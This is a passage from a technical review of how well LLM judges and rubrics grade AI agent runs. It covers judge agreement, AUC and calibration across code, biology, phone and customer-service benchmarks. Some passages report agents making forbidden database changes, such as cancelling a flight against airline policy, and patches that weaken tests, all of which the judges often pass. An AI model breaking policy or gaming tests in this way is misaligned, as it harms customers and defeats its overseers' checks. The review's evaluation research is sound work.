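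When the judge graded the same run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the final-state check on only 56.2% of runs. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the check failed, and failed only 17 of the runs that the check passed. These counts imply a kappa of about 0.07, because a judge that passes 96% of runs would agree with the check by chance about as often as the check passes a run.

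In one of Im's examples, a customer asks an agent to cancel a flight reservation that the airline's policy does not allow it to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends pleasantly. The tool call in the record shows a cancellation that the customer wanted, so a judge that has not seen the policy has little reason to object.

The final-state check can also be wrong, so Im and a colleague labeled 120 of the runs by hand, without seeing any automated verdict. They labeled separately whether the agent had handled the task correctly, followed the policy, and changed the database only when it should have. With the sample weighted to represent all the runs, the final-state check agreed with their task-correctness labels 81.8% of the time, and the judge agreed with them 58.4% of the time. A rule that passed every run would have agreed with them 56.8% of the time.

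In 11 of these runs, the agent had made a forbidden change to the database, and the judge passed all 11. Im suspected that the judge might be missing evidence, because its input contained only shortened versions of long tool results and conversations. When given the full record, the judge still passed 10 of the 11.

Giving the judge the airline's or shop's policy document seems the obvious remedy. Im tried it on three models, all with the full record:

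| Grader | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct runs failed, of 55 | Agreement with people on task correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 0 | 61.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 | 61.7% |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 | 58.0% |
| Final-state check | 0 | 9 | 81.8% |

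The policy made almost no difference to the two weaker judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger reasoning model, caught every forbidden change when given the policy, but it also marked as failures 40 of the 55 runs that people had found correct in every respect. Part of the reason may be that the two annotators had agreed to overlook missteps that the agent corrected before the end, while a judge with a long list of rules may count each one.

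People also found the policy hard to apply. Even after the annotators had discussed the criterion and relabeled the runs, their kappa on policy compliance was 0.306. No automated grader in the main comparison did better on this question than labeling every run compliant would have. If two people applying the same policy often disagree, a judge's low agreement with their final labels is partly a sign that the question needs a more precise definition.

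Im also tested a rule that uses no model and compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one. The rule caught all 11 forbidden changes, but mostly by definition, because Im selected those runs for having a change that the task did not call for. A fairer test is the 53 runs in which the annotators found any fault with the decision to change the database. The rule caught 24 of them, GPT-4.1-mini caught between 6 and 9 depending on its input, and GPT-5.6 Sol caught 34 without the policy. Most of the faults that the rule missed were changes of the right kind with the wrong content or timing. A booking moved to the wrong date would be an example.

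The rule's overall agreement with people on task correctness was 76.6%, and no judge was significantly better. The rule needs one piece of the answer key for each task, which is whether the request should lead to a change in the database. A company can often say this in advance for each kind of request, even when it can't specify the database's exact final state.

Im's results only partly support Bodhwani and colleagues' conclusion that a judge's reliability depends on the evidence it gets and not on how capable the model is. With the same record and no policy, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with people 13 points more often than GPT-4.1-mini did, so capability mattered a good deal. Extra evidence helped only if the judge could apply it as the people did.

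### Harder tasks and reference answers

The most direct evidence an evaluator can give a judge is a correct answer to compare with. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps and how well judges perform as tasks get harder. It uses 3,808 office-style tasks, each requiring an agent to call several software tools in the right order. Each task has an easy, a medium and a hard version. The request in the hard version is vaguer, but the correct tool calls are the same.

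Five models wrote the tool calls. A program compared their work with the correct sequence on four points: the choice of tools, the inputs to each tool, the order of the calls, and whether the calls covered the whole request. Six judges scored the same four points as 0, 0.5 or 1, once with the correct sequence in view and once without it. Verma and colleagues then measured how close the judge's scores were to the program's:

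closeness = 100% × (1 − average gap between the two scores)

Closeness is a more lenient measure than accuracy. If the program gives 0.8 and the judge gives 1, the closeness is 80%, even though the judge missed the fault. A judge that gave full marks to everything would have a closeness equal to the average score the program gave the work.

Closeness fell from the easy tasks to the hard ones for every pair of judge and agent, and it fell about one and a half times as fast when the judge had no reference answer. On hard tasks without a reference, closeness depended much more on the agent than on the judge. For all six judges, it was between 69% and 73% when they graded the weakest agent, SmolLM3-3B, and between 83% and 85% when they graded Llama-3.3-70B.

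Verma and colleagues interpret this as a limit on every judge, however capable. Their follow-up suggests that the prompt is part of the reason. When judges had no reference, the prompt told them to start from full marks. If judges seldom deduct anything, their closeness will be near the average quality of the agent's work, and so will be similar from judge to judge. When the researchers changed the starting point to 0.5, closeness rose by 5.6 points for the weakest agent and 4.1 for the next weakest, but by no more than 1 point for the other three. For weak agents, then, some of the error came from leniency caused by the prompt.

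Seeing the reference answer helped some judges and hurt others. Averaged over all agents and difficulty levels, it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's closeness by 3.9 points and GPT-5.4's by 1.5. Most of the loss was in judging the order of the calls. According to Verma and colleagues, these judges marked down sequences that differed from the reference but would have worked equally well.

To see how judges used the reference, the researchers replaced it with the answer to an unrelated task. This is what happened on the hard tasks when the agent was Llama-3.3-70B:

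| Judge | No reference | Correct reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.6% | 78.9% | 78.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 84.4% | 84.6% | 84.6% |

The presence of a reference seems to have made Gemini stricter regardless of what the reference contained. Verma and colleagues take the result as proof that Gemini anchors on whatever reference it gets, but that explanation fits the numbers less well. If Gemini had compared the agent's calls with the answer to a different task, it should have failed nearly all of them, and its closeness should have dropped sharply. Instead, its closeness was the same with either reference. A judge whose verdicts hardly change when it gets the wrong answer key isn't using the key, and an evaluator can easily check for this.

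Letting QwQ-32B reason step by step before answering changed its closeness by at most 0.3 points. Asking the judge for a separate score on each of the four points, instead of a free-form assessment, raised closeness by 4.8 to 6.5 points for one pairing of judge and agent, but lowered it by 0.8 points on the hard tasks for another.

### Judges that gather their own evidence

An evaluator can also let the judge look for evidence itself. *AJ-Bench* (2026) credits the idea to Zhuge and colleagues, who in 2025 gave a judge some of an agent's abilities. Later versions can run code or use a calculator, mostly to check answers to reasoning problems. On the well task, a judge like this could open the sensor files, redo the unit conversions and recalculate the trend, all without the answer key.

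RECLAIM's auditor, Claude Sonnet 5, treats the agent's final report as a set of unproven claims and traces each number back to the experiment that produced it. When the logs leave a claim in doubt, the auditor writes its own script to recalculate the result from the files the agent saved. It never repeats the experiment, so it can check only the logs and files from the original run.

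## How well do rubric scores separate successful runs from failed ones?

If a rubric's criteria don't match what the task requires, a judge can mark nearly all of them correctly and still produce a score that has little to do with success. To check whether rubric scores predict success, researchers score a set of runs with a rubric, check the same runs with an outcome grader, and compute the AUC, which is the probability that a random passing run outscores a random failing one. Four rubric studies from 2026 found AUCs between 0.77 and 0.89. Three of these figures compare runs across different tasks, while the fourth compares runs only within each task, so it isn't directly comparable to the others.

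### Biology tasks with a fixed answer

Diks and colleagues released SpatialBench-Long in May 2026. Its 24 tasks come from four bodies of research, three on cancer and one on the optic nerve in mice. For each task, the agent gets raw tissue measurements and a description of the experiment, but no instructions for the analysis. The researchers took candidate answers from scientific papers, kept those they could reproduce from the data, and removed details that would identify the original study. The agent builds its answer from a fixed vocabulary, and the run passes only if the answer matches the key exactly.

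In one task, the agent must find which patterns of gene activity mark the part of a lung tumor most closely related to its distant metastases. The cells carry inherited genetic edits that reveal which ones share an ancestor. The rubric follows the main decisions:

- combine the location data with the ancestry data
- outline the primary tumors
- match metastases to them by ancestry, not by similar gene activity
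- mark out a continuous region within the tumor
- look for patterns that hold across several layers of it

The key lists five patterns that are stronger in that region and two that are weaker. An agent can earn a high score and still fail if it does everything right until the last step and then checks only one layer.

Eleven models attempted each task three times with the same set of tools, for 792 runs. Four judges (Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4) scored the runs, and the researchers averaged their scores. The mean rubric score was 72.2% for passing runs and 45.8% for failing runs. The AUC was 0.79, with a wide 95% confidence interval (0.70 to 0.88) because only 47 runs passed.

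In June, Diks and colleagues followed with scBench-Long, which applies the same design to measurements of single cells. Its 21 tasks draw on five bodies of research, including work on melanoma, COVID-19 lung damage and embryos that combine human and monkey cells. Seventeen combinations of model and tools each attempted every task three times, and 1,068 runs finished. Rubric scores averaged 75.9% for passing runs and 58.7% for failing runs, with an AUC of 0.77.

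### Why the correlation looks weak

The correlation between rubric score and passing was 0.29 on scBench-Long and, as the first section noted, only 0.24 on SpatialBench-Long, largely because so few runs passed. A formula shows how large this effect is. For a yes-or-no outcome, the correlation is

r = (mean score of passes − mean score of failures) / SD × √(p(1 − p))

where SD is the standard deviation of all the scores and p is the base rate. The last factor is 0.5 when half of the runs pass, but only 0.24 when 5.9% do. Suppose half of the runs on SpatialBench-Long had passed, and passing and failing runs had kept the same average scores and a similar spread. Then r would have been about 0.46. The AUC would still have been 0.79, because it always compares one passing run with one failing run, however rare passes are.

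This also explains why scBench-Long has the higher correlation of the two benchmarks but the slightly lower AUC. Passes were twice as common there.

### Runs on the same task or on different tasks

A pooled AUC compares passing and failing runs from the whole benchmark, whichever tasks they come from. A within-task AUC compares only runs on the same task, and researchers then average it over the tasks. The two can be far apart, as in these invented examples, each with two tasks and four runs per task:

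| Example | Task 1 | Task 2 | AUC within each task | Pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores follow difficulty | 3 passes and 1 failure, all at 0.90 | 1 pass and 3 failures, all at 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| One rubric is stricter | 1 pass at 0.95, 3 failures at 0.85 | 3 passes at 0.60, 1 failure at 0.30 | 1 | 0.44 |

In the first example, every run on a task gets the same score, so the score can't separate passes from failures within a task. The pooled AUC is still 0.75 because most of the passes are on the easier task, where scores are higher. In the second example, every pass scores higher than every failure on the same task, but the rubric for task 1 gives much higher scores, so the pooled AUC falls below 0.5.

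Evaluators need the pooled figure to find likely successes among runs from different tasks, and the within-task figure to choose the best of several attempts at one task. The within-task comparison is also the better test of a rubric, because differences in difficulty between tasks can't inflate the result. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) uses this comparison to train a model to write rubrics. The method runs the same subtask several times from an identical starting point and rewards rubrics that score verified successes above verified failures.

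This distinction matters for scBench-Long because its tasks varied widely in difficulty. Five of the 21 tasks had no passing runs, while the easiest had 26 in 51 runs. A score of 1 for every run on the easiest task, 0 for every run on the five unsolved tasks, and 0.5 for all other runs would have a pooled AUC of about 0.70, despite containing no information about how well any particular run went. Real rubric scores may not follow difficulty this closely, but a pooled AUC of 0.77 can't show how much of the separation happens within tasks.

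For SpatialBench-Long, Diks and colleagues tested whether task difficulty explains the correlation between rubric scores and success. They subtracted each task's average from both the rubric scores and a graded measure of success, which removes differences in difficulty. The correlation barely changed, going from 0.36 to 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.51), so task difficulty alone doesn't explain it.

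The researchers describe their measure of success as the pass rate over an agent's repeated attempts at a task, but it probably also includes partial credit for the answer. Only 47 runs passed, so at most 141 runs (47 sets of three attempts) could have a pass rate above zero, yet the researchers count 275 such runs. The analysis is good evidence that, on the same task, higher rubric scores go with better answers, but it doesn't show how likely a passing run is to score higher than a failing one.

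### Code patches

More data is available for software tasks, because many systems have attempted the same problems. Both main studies use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from twelve open-source Python projects. A patch counts as a success if it passes all the tests for its issue.

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the rubrics. For each issue, the model explored the project's code for up to 30 turns, without access to the hidden tests or the accepted solution. It then wrote weighted yes-or-no criteria in four groups:

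- **File change:** whether the edits are small and in the right place
- **Spec alignment:** whether the patch does what the issue asks
- **Integrity:** whether it avoids weakening tests, renaming things unnecessarily or causing other collateral damage
- **Runtime:** whether the code looks likely to behave correctly when it runs

GPT-5 graded each patch on the rubric's criteria, seeing only the issue, the rubric and the patch. The patches came from Qwen3-32B, a fairly weak open model that made 16 attempts at each issue and succeeded in 22.6% of them. Passing patches mostly scored between 0.85 and 1, while failing ones often scored around 0.4 to 0.5. The pooled AUC was 0.886. The area under the precision-recall curve, a more demanding measure when passes are uncommon, was 0.722, compared with about 0.23 for random scores.

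Another of their tests removes differences in difficulty and between agents by comparing 16 patches from the same model for each issue. An evaluator submits the patch with the highest rubric score and checks whether it passes. Choosing at random would solve 22.6% of the issues, and choosing by rubric solved 40.6%. The best possible result was 51.4%, because none of the 16 patches passed on the other issues. Choosing by rubric therefore achieved a little over 60% of the possible gain over random choice.

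Gerek and colleagues adapted this method and reported the within-task AUC directly. They scored 7,291 patches from fifteen systems on the benchmark's public leaderboard. About half of the patches had passed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote one rubric per issue, and GPT-5.4 marked the criteria. They told Sonnet to write criteria that any correct solution could satisfy, and to aim for about eight criteria plus one for every twelve lines changed in the accepted solution. Sonnet was given the size of that solution but not the solution itself. The typical rubric had ten criteria.

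A within-task AUC needs at least one pass and one failure. That excluded 35 issues that every system solved and 65 that none did. These are the results for the other 400:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean within-task AUC | 0.826 (95% confidence interval 0.805 to 0.847) |
| Median | 0.901 |
| Issues with every pass above every failure | 109 (27%) |
| Issues at or below chance | 35 (9%) |

The rubrics usually separated successful patches from failed ones well, but on about one issue in eleven they did no better than guessing, or worse. Some of this variation between issues is noise. For example, if thirteen systems attempt an issue and only one fails, the AUC for that issue depends entirely on how the failing patch's score compares with the other twelve. Even so, someone evaluating a single task can't tell from the average AUC whether their rubric is one of the bad ones.

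Differences between systems may also account for part of the 0.826 AUC. A stronger system passes more often, and its patches may look better to a judge whether or not they pass. That would raise the AUC even if the judge couldn't tell that system's successes from its failures.

All four groups of criteria together separated successful runs from failed ones better than any single group did, so the groups must carry partly different information. The integrity criteria were the weakest, with an AUC of 0.583 against about 0.76 or 0.77 for each of the other groups. This fits what Raghavendra and colleagues saw when failing patches still scored well on integrity.

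### Other fields

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) collected 931 runs by four phone agents on 289 tasks. Two to four people decided whether each run had succeeded. They agreed 88.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. One of the judging methods works much like a rubric. A model splits the instruction into necessary sub-goals and checks the screenshots to see whether the agent achieved each one. The share of sub-goals achieved separated successful runs from failed ones with a pooled AUC of 0.82 to 0.88, depending on which of five models did the judging.

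*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a small test in which a judge checked every step of 89 solutions to problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. The solutions came from three versions of one model. The judge found all the steps correct in 28 of the 30 solutions with the right answer and in 11 of the 59 with the wrong answer. For a yes-or-no verdict, the AUC equals the balanced accuracy, which is 0.87 here. The judge had no problem-specific rubric, so this result is only a rough guide to how well rubrics work in mathematics.

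The table combines these results with the customer-service ratings from the previous section. In that study, the human raters' satisfaction scores had an AUC of just 0.44.

| Study | What the judge scored | Runs | Passing | Type of AUC | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diks and colleagues, tissue biology | Key analysis decisions | 792 | 5.9% | Pooled | 0.79 |
| Diks and colleagues, single-cell biology | Key analysis decisions | 1,068 | 11.7% | Pooled | 0.77 |
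| Raghavendra and colleagues, code | Criteria for the patch | About 8,000 | 22.6% | Pooled | 0.886 |
| Gerek and colleagues, code | Criteria for the patch | 7,291 | 50.5% | Within task | 0.826 |
| Wang and colleagues, phones | Share of sub-goals | 931 | 52.8% | Pooled | 0.82–0.88 |
| *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, mathematics | Whether all steps are correct | 89 | 34% | Pooled | 0.87 |
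| Bodhwani and colleagues, customer service | One overall rating, as a supervisor | About 3,700 | 59.8% | Pooled | 0.73 |

### Is a rubric better than a single question?

On phone tasks, asking the judge directly whether a run succeeded works at least as well as using a rubric. Wang and colleagues built a simple judge that looks at up to 48 screenshots and gives one verdict on the whole task. With GPT-5-mini as the model, it judged 90.8% of runs correctly, which is equivalent to an AUC of about 0.9. The same model's sub-goal scores had an AUC of 0.88. The single verdict did better than the sub-goal scores for four of the five judge models.

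The comparison puts rubrics at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the model wrote the sub-goals from the instruction alone and checked them against a few screenshots at a time. Wang and colleagues got the best results by counting how many of six judging methods rated a run a success. That count separated successful runs from failed ones with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.96.

In coding, the rubric did better than a direct question. Raghavendra and colleagues also asked GPT-5 how likely each patch was to be correct. Choosing the best of Qwen3-32B's 16 patches this way solved 37.1% of issues, compared with 40.6% using the rubric. For Qwen3-Coder, a stronger model, the figures were 50.2% and 54.2%. The rubric probably helps because it gives the judge information about the rest of the code that isn't in the issue or the patch. A judge of phone tasks that sees the screenshots already has most of the information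 it needs.

### What might explain the better results

The results are only weak evidence that rubrics work better for code. The highest AUC is in coding and the lowest rubric AUC is in biology, but the confidence interval for SpatialBench-Long reaches 0.88, and the studies differ in their agents, judges, tasks and base rates. There is some direct evidence for a few of the possible explanations for the gap in AUC.

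The knowledge that goes into the rubric seems to matter more than the judge that applies it. Raghavendra and colleagues varied each in turn, and measured how many issues they could solve by choosing among 16 patches:

| Change | Patches from | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric writer can't see the project's code | Qwen3-32B | 4.0 points fewer |
| Rubric writer can't see the project's code | Qwen3-Coder | 1.4 points fewer |
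| Qwen3-32B writes the rubric instead of a leading model | Qwen3-Coder | About 43% instead of 54% |
| GPT-5-mini judges instead of GPT-5 at high reasoning effort | Qwen3-Coder | 52.6% instead of 55.0% |

Choosing at random among Qwen3-Coder's patches would have solved 39.6% of issues, so rubrics from the weak writer were hardly worth using. About a quarter of these rubrics were missing or unreadable, but that explains only a small part of the gap. The difference between judges is close to the margin of error.

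Raghavendra and colleagues suggest that strong models write better rubrics partly because they write more criteria. Gerek and colleagues found no sign of this when they tried three rules for rubric length on 32 issues from one project. The rules gave averages of 10.4, 12.3 and 22.8 criteria per rubric, and the within-task AUC stayed between 0.751 and 0.754. Both the sample and the code changes were small, so length could still matter for bigger tasks.

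Tuning a rubric on known outcomes might help, but the evidence is thin. Gerek and colleagues used pass/fail labels to refine the instructions for their rubric writer. The AUC was 0.838 on the 415 issues they hadn't used for tuning and 0.760 on the 85 they had, so overfitting doesn't explain their good result. But they don't report how well the untuned instructions would have done. Quinn and colleagues compared a tuned rubric with a generic one on customer-service runs. The judge passed 17.3% of failed runs with the generic rubric and 11.5% with the tuned one. That difference came from three runs, and overall agreement with the true outcomes didn't change significantly.

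The AUCs may also be lower in biology because rubrics about process work less well than rubrics about results. The biology judges graded decisions made along the way, while the coding judges saw only the finished patch. People also find process harder to judge. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), human annotators had a kappa of 0.57 on whether an agent had reached its goal, but 0.45 on whether its process was correct. On process scores from a rubric, with 0.8 as the pass mark, kappa was 0.36. Nobody has tested whether this explains the lower AUCs. The strict answer key could be just as important, since a run that gets six of the seven gene patterns right fails, just like a run that gets none right.

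Some of the advantage in coding may not carry over to new tasks. The SWE-bench Verified issues and their solutions were public before the rubric-writing models finished training, so a model may have memorized the accepted solution and written criteria that match it. Gerek and colleagues split the passing patches by how closely they resembled that solution. The within-task AUC was 0.872 for the similar patches and 0.763 for those that solved the problem differently. Memorization could explain this gap, but so could criteria that are too specific about how to fix the problem. For tasks with several good solutions, 0.763 is probably the safer estimate.

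### Separation may shrink as agents improve

The best agents of mid-2026 passed 11.1% of runs on SpatialBench-Long and 25.4% on scBench-Long, the two biology benchmarks. A higher pass rate would not by itself change the AUC, but better agents also fail in different ways, and that can change it.

In the coding data, passing patches had similar average scores whichever of the fifteen systems wrote them, between 0.77 and 0.88, but failing patches scored higher the stronger the system was. Passing patches averaged 0.48 more than failing ones for the weakest system and only 0.06 more for the strongest. A strong system's failures more often come close to working. Among the strongest system's failing patches, 29.8% passed at least some of the tests the fix had to satisfy, compared with 3.8% for the weakest system.

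These averages don't prove that the rubric works badly for comparing a strong agent's attempts at the same task, because they combine different issues and the strongest system fails mostly on the hard ones. Testing that would require many attempts at each task by one strong agent. Raghavendra and colleagues ran this kind of test, but with two fairly weak models. Until someone measures it for a leading agent, a developer choosing among that agent's attempts should therefore expect less separation than the AUCs in the table suggest.

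## Does a given score mean the same chance of success across its range?

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every score on a benchmark turns 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.5 into 0.25, but the AUC stays the same because the order doesn't change. A developer deciding whether to accept a run that scored 0.9 needs to know how often runs with about that score succeed, which the AUC doesn't measure. The success rate can rise steeply with the score in one part of the scale and hardly at all in another.

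### Building a calibration curve

A calibration curve shows how the pass rate changes with the score. To draw one, an evaluator groups runs with known outcomes into bins by rubric score. The bins can cover equal ranges of the score, such as 0.8 to 0.9, or hold equal numbers of runs. The evaluator then plots each bin's pass rate against its average score. If the score matches the probability of success, the points lie on the diagonal, so about 80% of the runs in the bin around 0.8 pass. If the points rise steadily but lie off the diagonal, a higher score still means a better chance of success, and the evaluator has to read that chance off the curve.

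Each point also needs an interval, because pass rates in small bins are unstable. If 3 runs out of 20 pass, the rate is 15%, but the 95% interval runs from 5% to 36%, using Wilson's method, which suits small samples and rare passes. If 30 out of 200 pass, the same 15% rate has an interval from 11% to 21%. More bins show the shape of the curve in finer detail but leave fewer runs in each.

Two averages are enough to spot gross miscalibration. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that the average gap between scores and pass rates can't be smaller than the difference between the overall average score and the overall pass rate. For three of the benchmarks in the previous section, that gives:

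| Benchmark | Average score | Pass rate | Smallest possible average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialBench-Long (tissue biology) | 47% | 5.9% | 41 points |
| scBench-Long (single-cell biology) | 61% | 11.7% | 49 points |
| SWE-bench Verified (code patches) | 68% | 50.5% | 17 points |

None of the researchers who produced these scores present them as probabilities. The gaps show how large an error a reader would make by treating them as probabilities.

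### What the curves show

Diks and colleagues found that runs in the top tenth of scores on SpatialBench-Long passed 34.2% of the time, but below that group, pass rates were noisy and did not rise steadily with the score. The small number of passes probably explains much of this. A tenth of the runs is about 79, so about 27 of the 47 passes were in the top group, and the other nine groups averaged about two each. One additional pass raises a group's pass rate by more than a percentage point, which is a lot when the rate is around 3%. With so few passes, these data can't show whether a middling score means a better chance of success than a slightly lower one.

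The pattern among the highest scores was similar on scBench-Long. In the best-scored tenth, 47 of 106 runs passed (44%, 95% interval 35% to 54%), compared with 8% of all other runs. More than half of the best-scored runs still failed. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the runs as independent, and runs on the same task tend to pass or fail together.

GAUGE, a customer-service study by Bodhwani and colleagues, has enough data to show the success rate at each of the judge's seven ratings. Across the 3,686 rated conversations by 25 agents, the success rate rose almost steadily with the rating. It rose less evenly across 718 conversations by one agent that the researchers had deliberately damaged in some configurations, where conversations rated 4 or 5 succeeded less often than those rated 3.

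That dip may be due to chance. Only 54 conversations were rated 4 and 60 were rated 5, and the intervals for both ratings overlap with the one for a rating of 3. A success rate near 40% measured on 54 conversations has a margin of about 13 points on either side. Bodhwani and colleagues conclude only that middle ratings add little information about success in this set. They recommend using the judge to rank agents, not to estimate probabilities.

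For some purposes, only the top of the scale needs to be reliable. In *RubricRefine*, LeVine, Evers and colleagues (2026) had models write programs that call several software tools. Before a program ran, the model scored it from 1 to 10 against a rubric, with 10 reserved for code with no violations. For two of the smaller models, the highest-scored of five programs succeeded 50% and 51% of the time, no better than when programs were picked by the model's own unaided rating. But when the same models kept repairing a program until it scored 10 or they ran out of attempts, success rose to 85% and 84%.

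LeVine and colleagues explain that choosing among candidates requires scores that track correctness across the whole range, while deciding when to stop only requires full marks to be a good sign of correctness. That is plausible, but the repair process also gave the model feedback on each failed criterion, which would have helped even if the scores tracked correctness poorly.

### How correct work scores

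Another test is to score work known to be correct, as Gerek and colleagues did with the accepted solutions to all 500 of their coding tasks. The average score was 0.814 and the median 0.880. A quarter of the solutions scored below 0.739, and 47 (9.4%) scored below 0.5, which is lower than the 0.513 average for agents' failing patches.

An accepted solution may score low because the rubric demands something the task doesn't require, because the solution has a real shortcoming that the tests don't catch, or because the judge made a mistake. The solutions lost the most on criteria about which files and functions to edit, where they averaged 0.750. Overly specific criteria would produce that pattern, but Gerek and colleagues say they can't separate the three causes with their data.

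When a task has an accepted solution, the evaluator can score that solution on the task's rubric as a reference point. If the accepted solution gets 0.6, an agent's 0.6 on that task is weak evidence of failure, but the same score would be stronger evidence if the accepted solution got 1.

### The same score at a different base rate

A calibration curve depends on how many of the runs pass overall. The effect is easiest to see with a likelihood ratio, which is the share of passing runs that fall in a score band divided by the share of failing runs that do. On scBench-Long, the top tenth contained 47 of the 125 passing runs (37.6%) and 59 of the 943 failing ones (6.3%), so its likelihood ratio was about 6. The chance of success in the band follows from

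odds of success in the band = overall odds of success × likelihood ratio

where the odds are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. If the likelihood ratio stays at 6, the chance of success in the band changes with the base rate like this:

| Runs that pass overall | Overall odds | Odds in the band | Chance of success in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.064 | 0.38 | 28% |
| 11.7% (scBench-Long) | 0.133 | 0.80 | 44% |
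| 25% | 0.333 | 2 | 67% |
| 50% | 1 | 6 | 86% |

The score is equally informative in every row, but in the first row a run in the band probably failed, and in the last row such a run very probably passed.

The base rate can matter more than the quality of the score. In the coding study, half of all patches passed. At least half of the passing patches scored 0.836 or higher, compared with 17.9% of the failing ones. The likelihood ratio for that band is therefore at least 2.8, and at least 74% of the patches in it passed. On SpatialBench-Long, the top-scoring tenth of runs had a likelihood ratio of about 8, but only 34.2% of them passed. The coding band may be much weaker evidence of success, but its patches passed more than twice as often because the base rate was higher.

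The same score can mean a different chance of success when the test conditions change. Bodhwani and colleagues repeated 216 simulated customer-service conversations with GPT-5.4 instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the customer, keeping the agent, tasks and judge the same. The agent's success rate fell from 32% to 21%. Among conversations that the judge rated 5 or higher, the share that had failed rose from 43.6% to 66.7%. If high ratings had remained equally strong evidence of success (the same likelihood ratio), the lower success rate would have raised this share to about 58%. The rest of the increase could be noise, or high ratings may have become weaker evidence.

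Likelihood ratios can also change as agents improve. As the previous section described, failing patches from stronger coding systems get higher scores. This puts a larger share of failures in the top band and lowers that band's likelihood ratio, which reduces the chance that a patch scored in that band passes. Stronger systems also pass more often, which raises that chance. An evaluator can't tell which effect is larger without checking some outcomes for the new agent.

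### Refitting the scale

If an evaluator has outcomes for some runs, they can fit a function that converts each score into an estimated chance of success. Logistic fitting, also called Platt scaling, uses an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers:

log-odds of success = a × (log-odds of the score) + b

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The value of a controls how strongly the estimate responds to the score, and b moves all the estimates up or down. If the base rate changes but the likelihood ratios stay the same, the evaluator can keep a and add to b the logarithm of the ratio of the new overall odds to the old. Going from a 6% base rate to 50% adds about 2.75. A simpler version, temperature scaling, leaves out b. It can make a judge's scores more or less extreme but can't correct for a new base rate.

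Isotonic regression assumes only that the chance of success never falls as the score rises. Suppose five equal-sized bins of runs, ordered by score, have pass rates of 5%, 12%, 8%, 20% and 40%. The second and third are out of order, so the method replaces both with their average, 10%. Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve, but with few runs it also fits noise.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used isotonic regression to adjust the scores of three model judges that graded diagnoses more strictly than an expert panel did. The researchers fitted the adjustments to the panel's scores for 300 diagnoses by models and 30 by hospital wards. The judges' average scores then matched the panel's, but the method guarantees this on the data used for fitting, so the match isn't evidence that the adjustments would work on other data. The adjustments also raised all the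 scores while the maximum stayed at 5, which narrowed their range and made differences between models look smaller.

### Does a fitted curve transfer?

Afrin and Shihab tested how well a curve fitted on one kind of task works on another. They used eight kinds of short task, including mathematics, reading comprehension and coding. Small models wrote the answers, and thirteen judges estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers then fitted a correction on one kind of task and applied it to another, in 1,176 combinations.

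By the study's measure, Platt scaling fitted on the original task did harm in 34% of transfers, compared with 9% for temperature scaling fitted on just 16 labeled answers from the new task. This suggests that checking even a few outcomes on the new task is better than reusing a curve fitted on the original one.

However, the judges in this study were unusually bad. Most were small models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and in the main set of transfers their uncorrected estimates had an average squared error of 0.414, whereas always answering 50% would give 0.25. A temperature that pulls extreme estimates toward 50% would reduce such judges' error while adding little information about which answers are correct. The study also used short answers, with only 40 items for each kind of task, so the percentages may not apply to rubric scores for long agent runs.

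Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee good calibration on a new task from that task's scores and inputs alone, without any outcomes, unless it makes assumptions about how the new task is related to the one used for calibration. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which uses isotonic regression to convert judge scores into expected outcomes, states one such assumption, that the way the data were selected has no further effect on the outcome once the prompt, the response and the score are known. An evaluator would need some outcomes from the new data to check this assumption.

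A study of voice agents shows how far off a transferred correction can be. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, compared human and model scores for customer calls to a retailer and a telecom company. They suggest correcting the judge with a straight line for each metric, but they did not test this. Their figures for one safety metric, which covers actions the agent can't undo, allow a rough check:

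| Calls | Human score | GPT-4.1's score |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.694 | 0.511 |
| Telecom | 0.993 | 0.199 |

Multiplying GPT-4.1's average score in retail by about 1.36 makes it match the human average. In telecom, the same correction gives only 0.27, while the human average is 0.993. These human scores come from one annotator, but the other two also gave telecom calls scores of about 0.8 or higher. Singh and colleagues suggest that the judges sometimes penalized agents for handing a risky request to a person, which was often the safe thing to do in telecom. If so, the rubric needs clearer wording, and rescaling the scores won't help.

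Bodhwani and colleagues also report that recalibration failed to transfer, but their method reweighted the ratings by the simulated customer's personality to improve the ranking of agents. This raised the rank correlation with true success from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data used for fitting, but the correlation was only 0.68 on personalities left out of the fitting. Combining four judges did no better than using the best one alone. Neither method converts ratings into chances of success, so these results don't count against logistic or isotonic fitting, though the reweighting result does show that a correction can improve the ranking on the data used to fit it and fail on new data.

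### Reference answers as anchors

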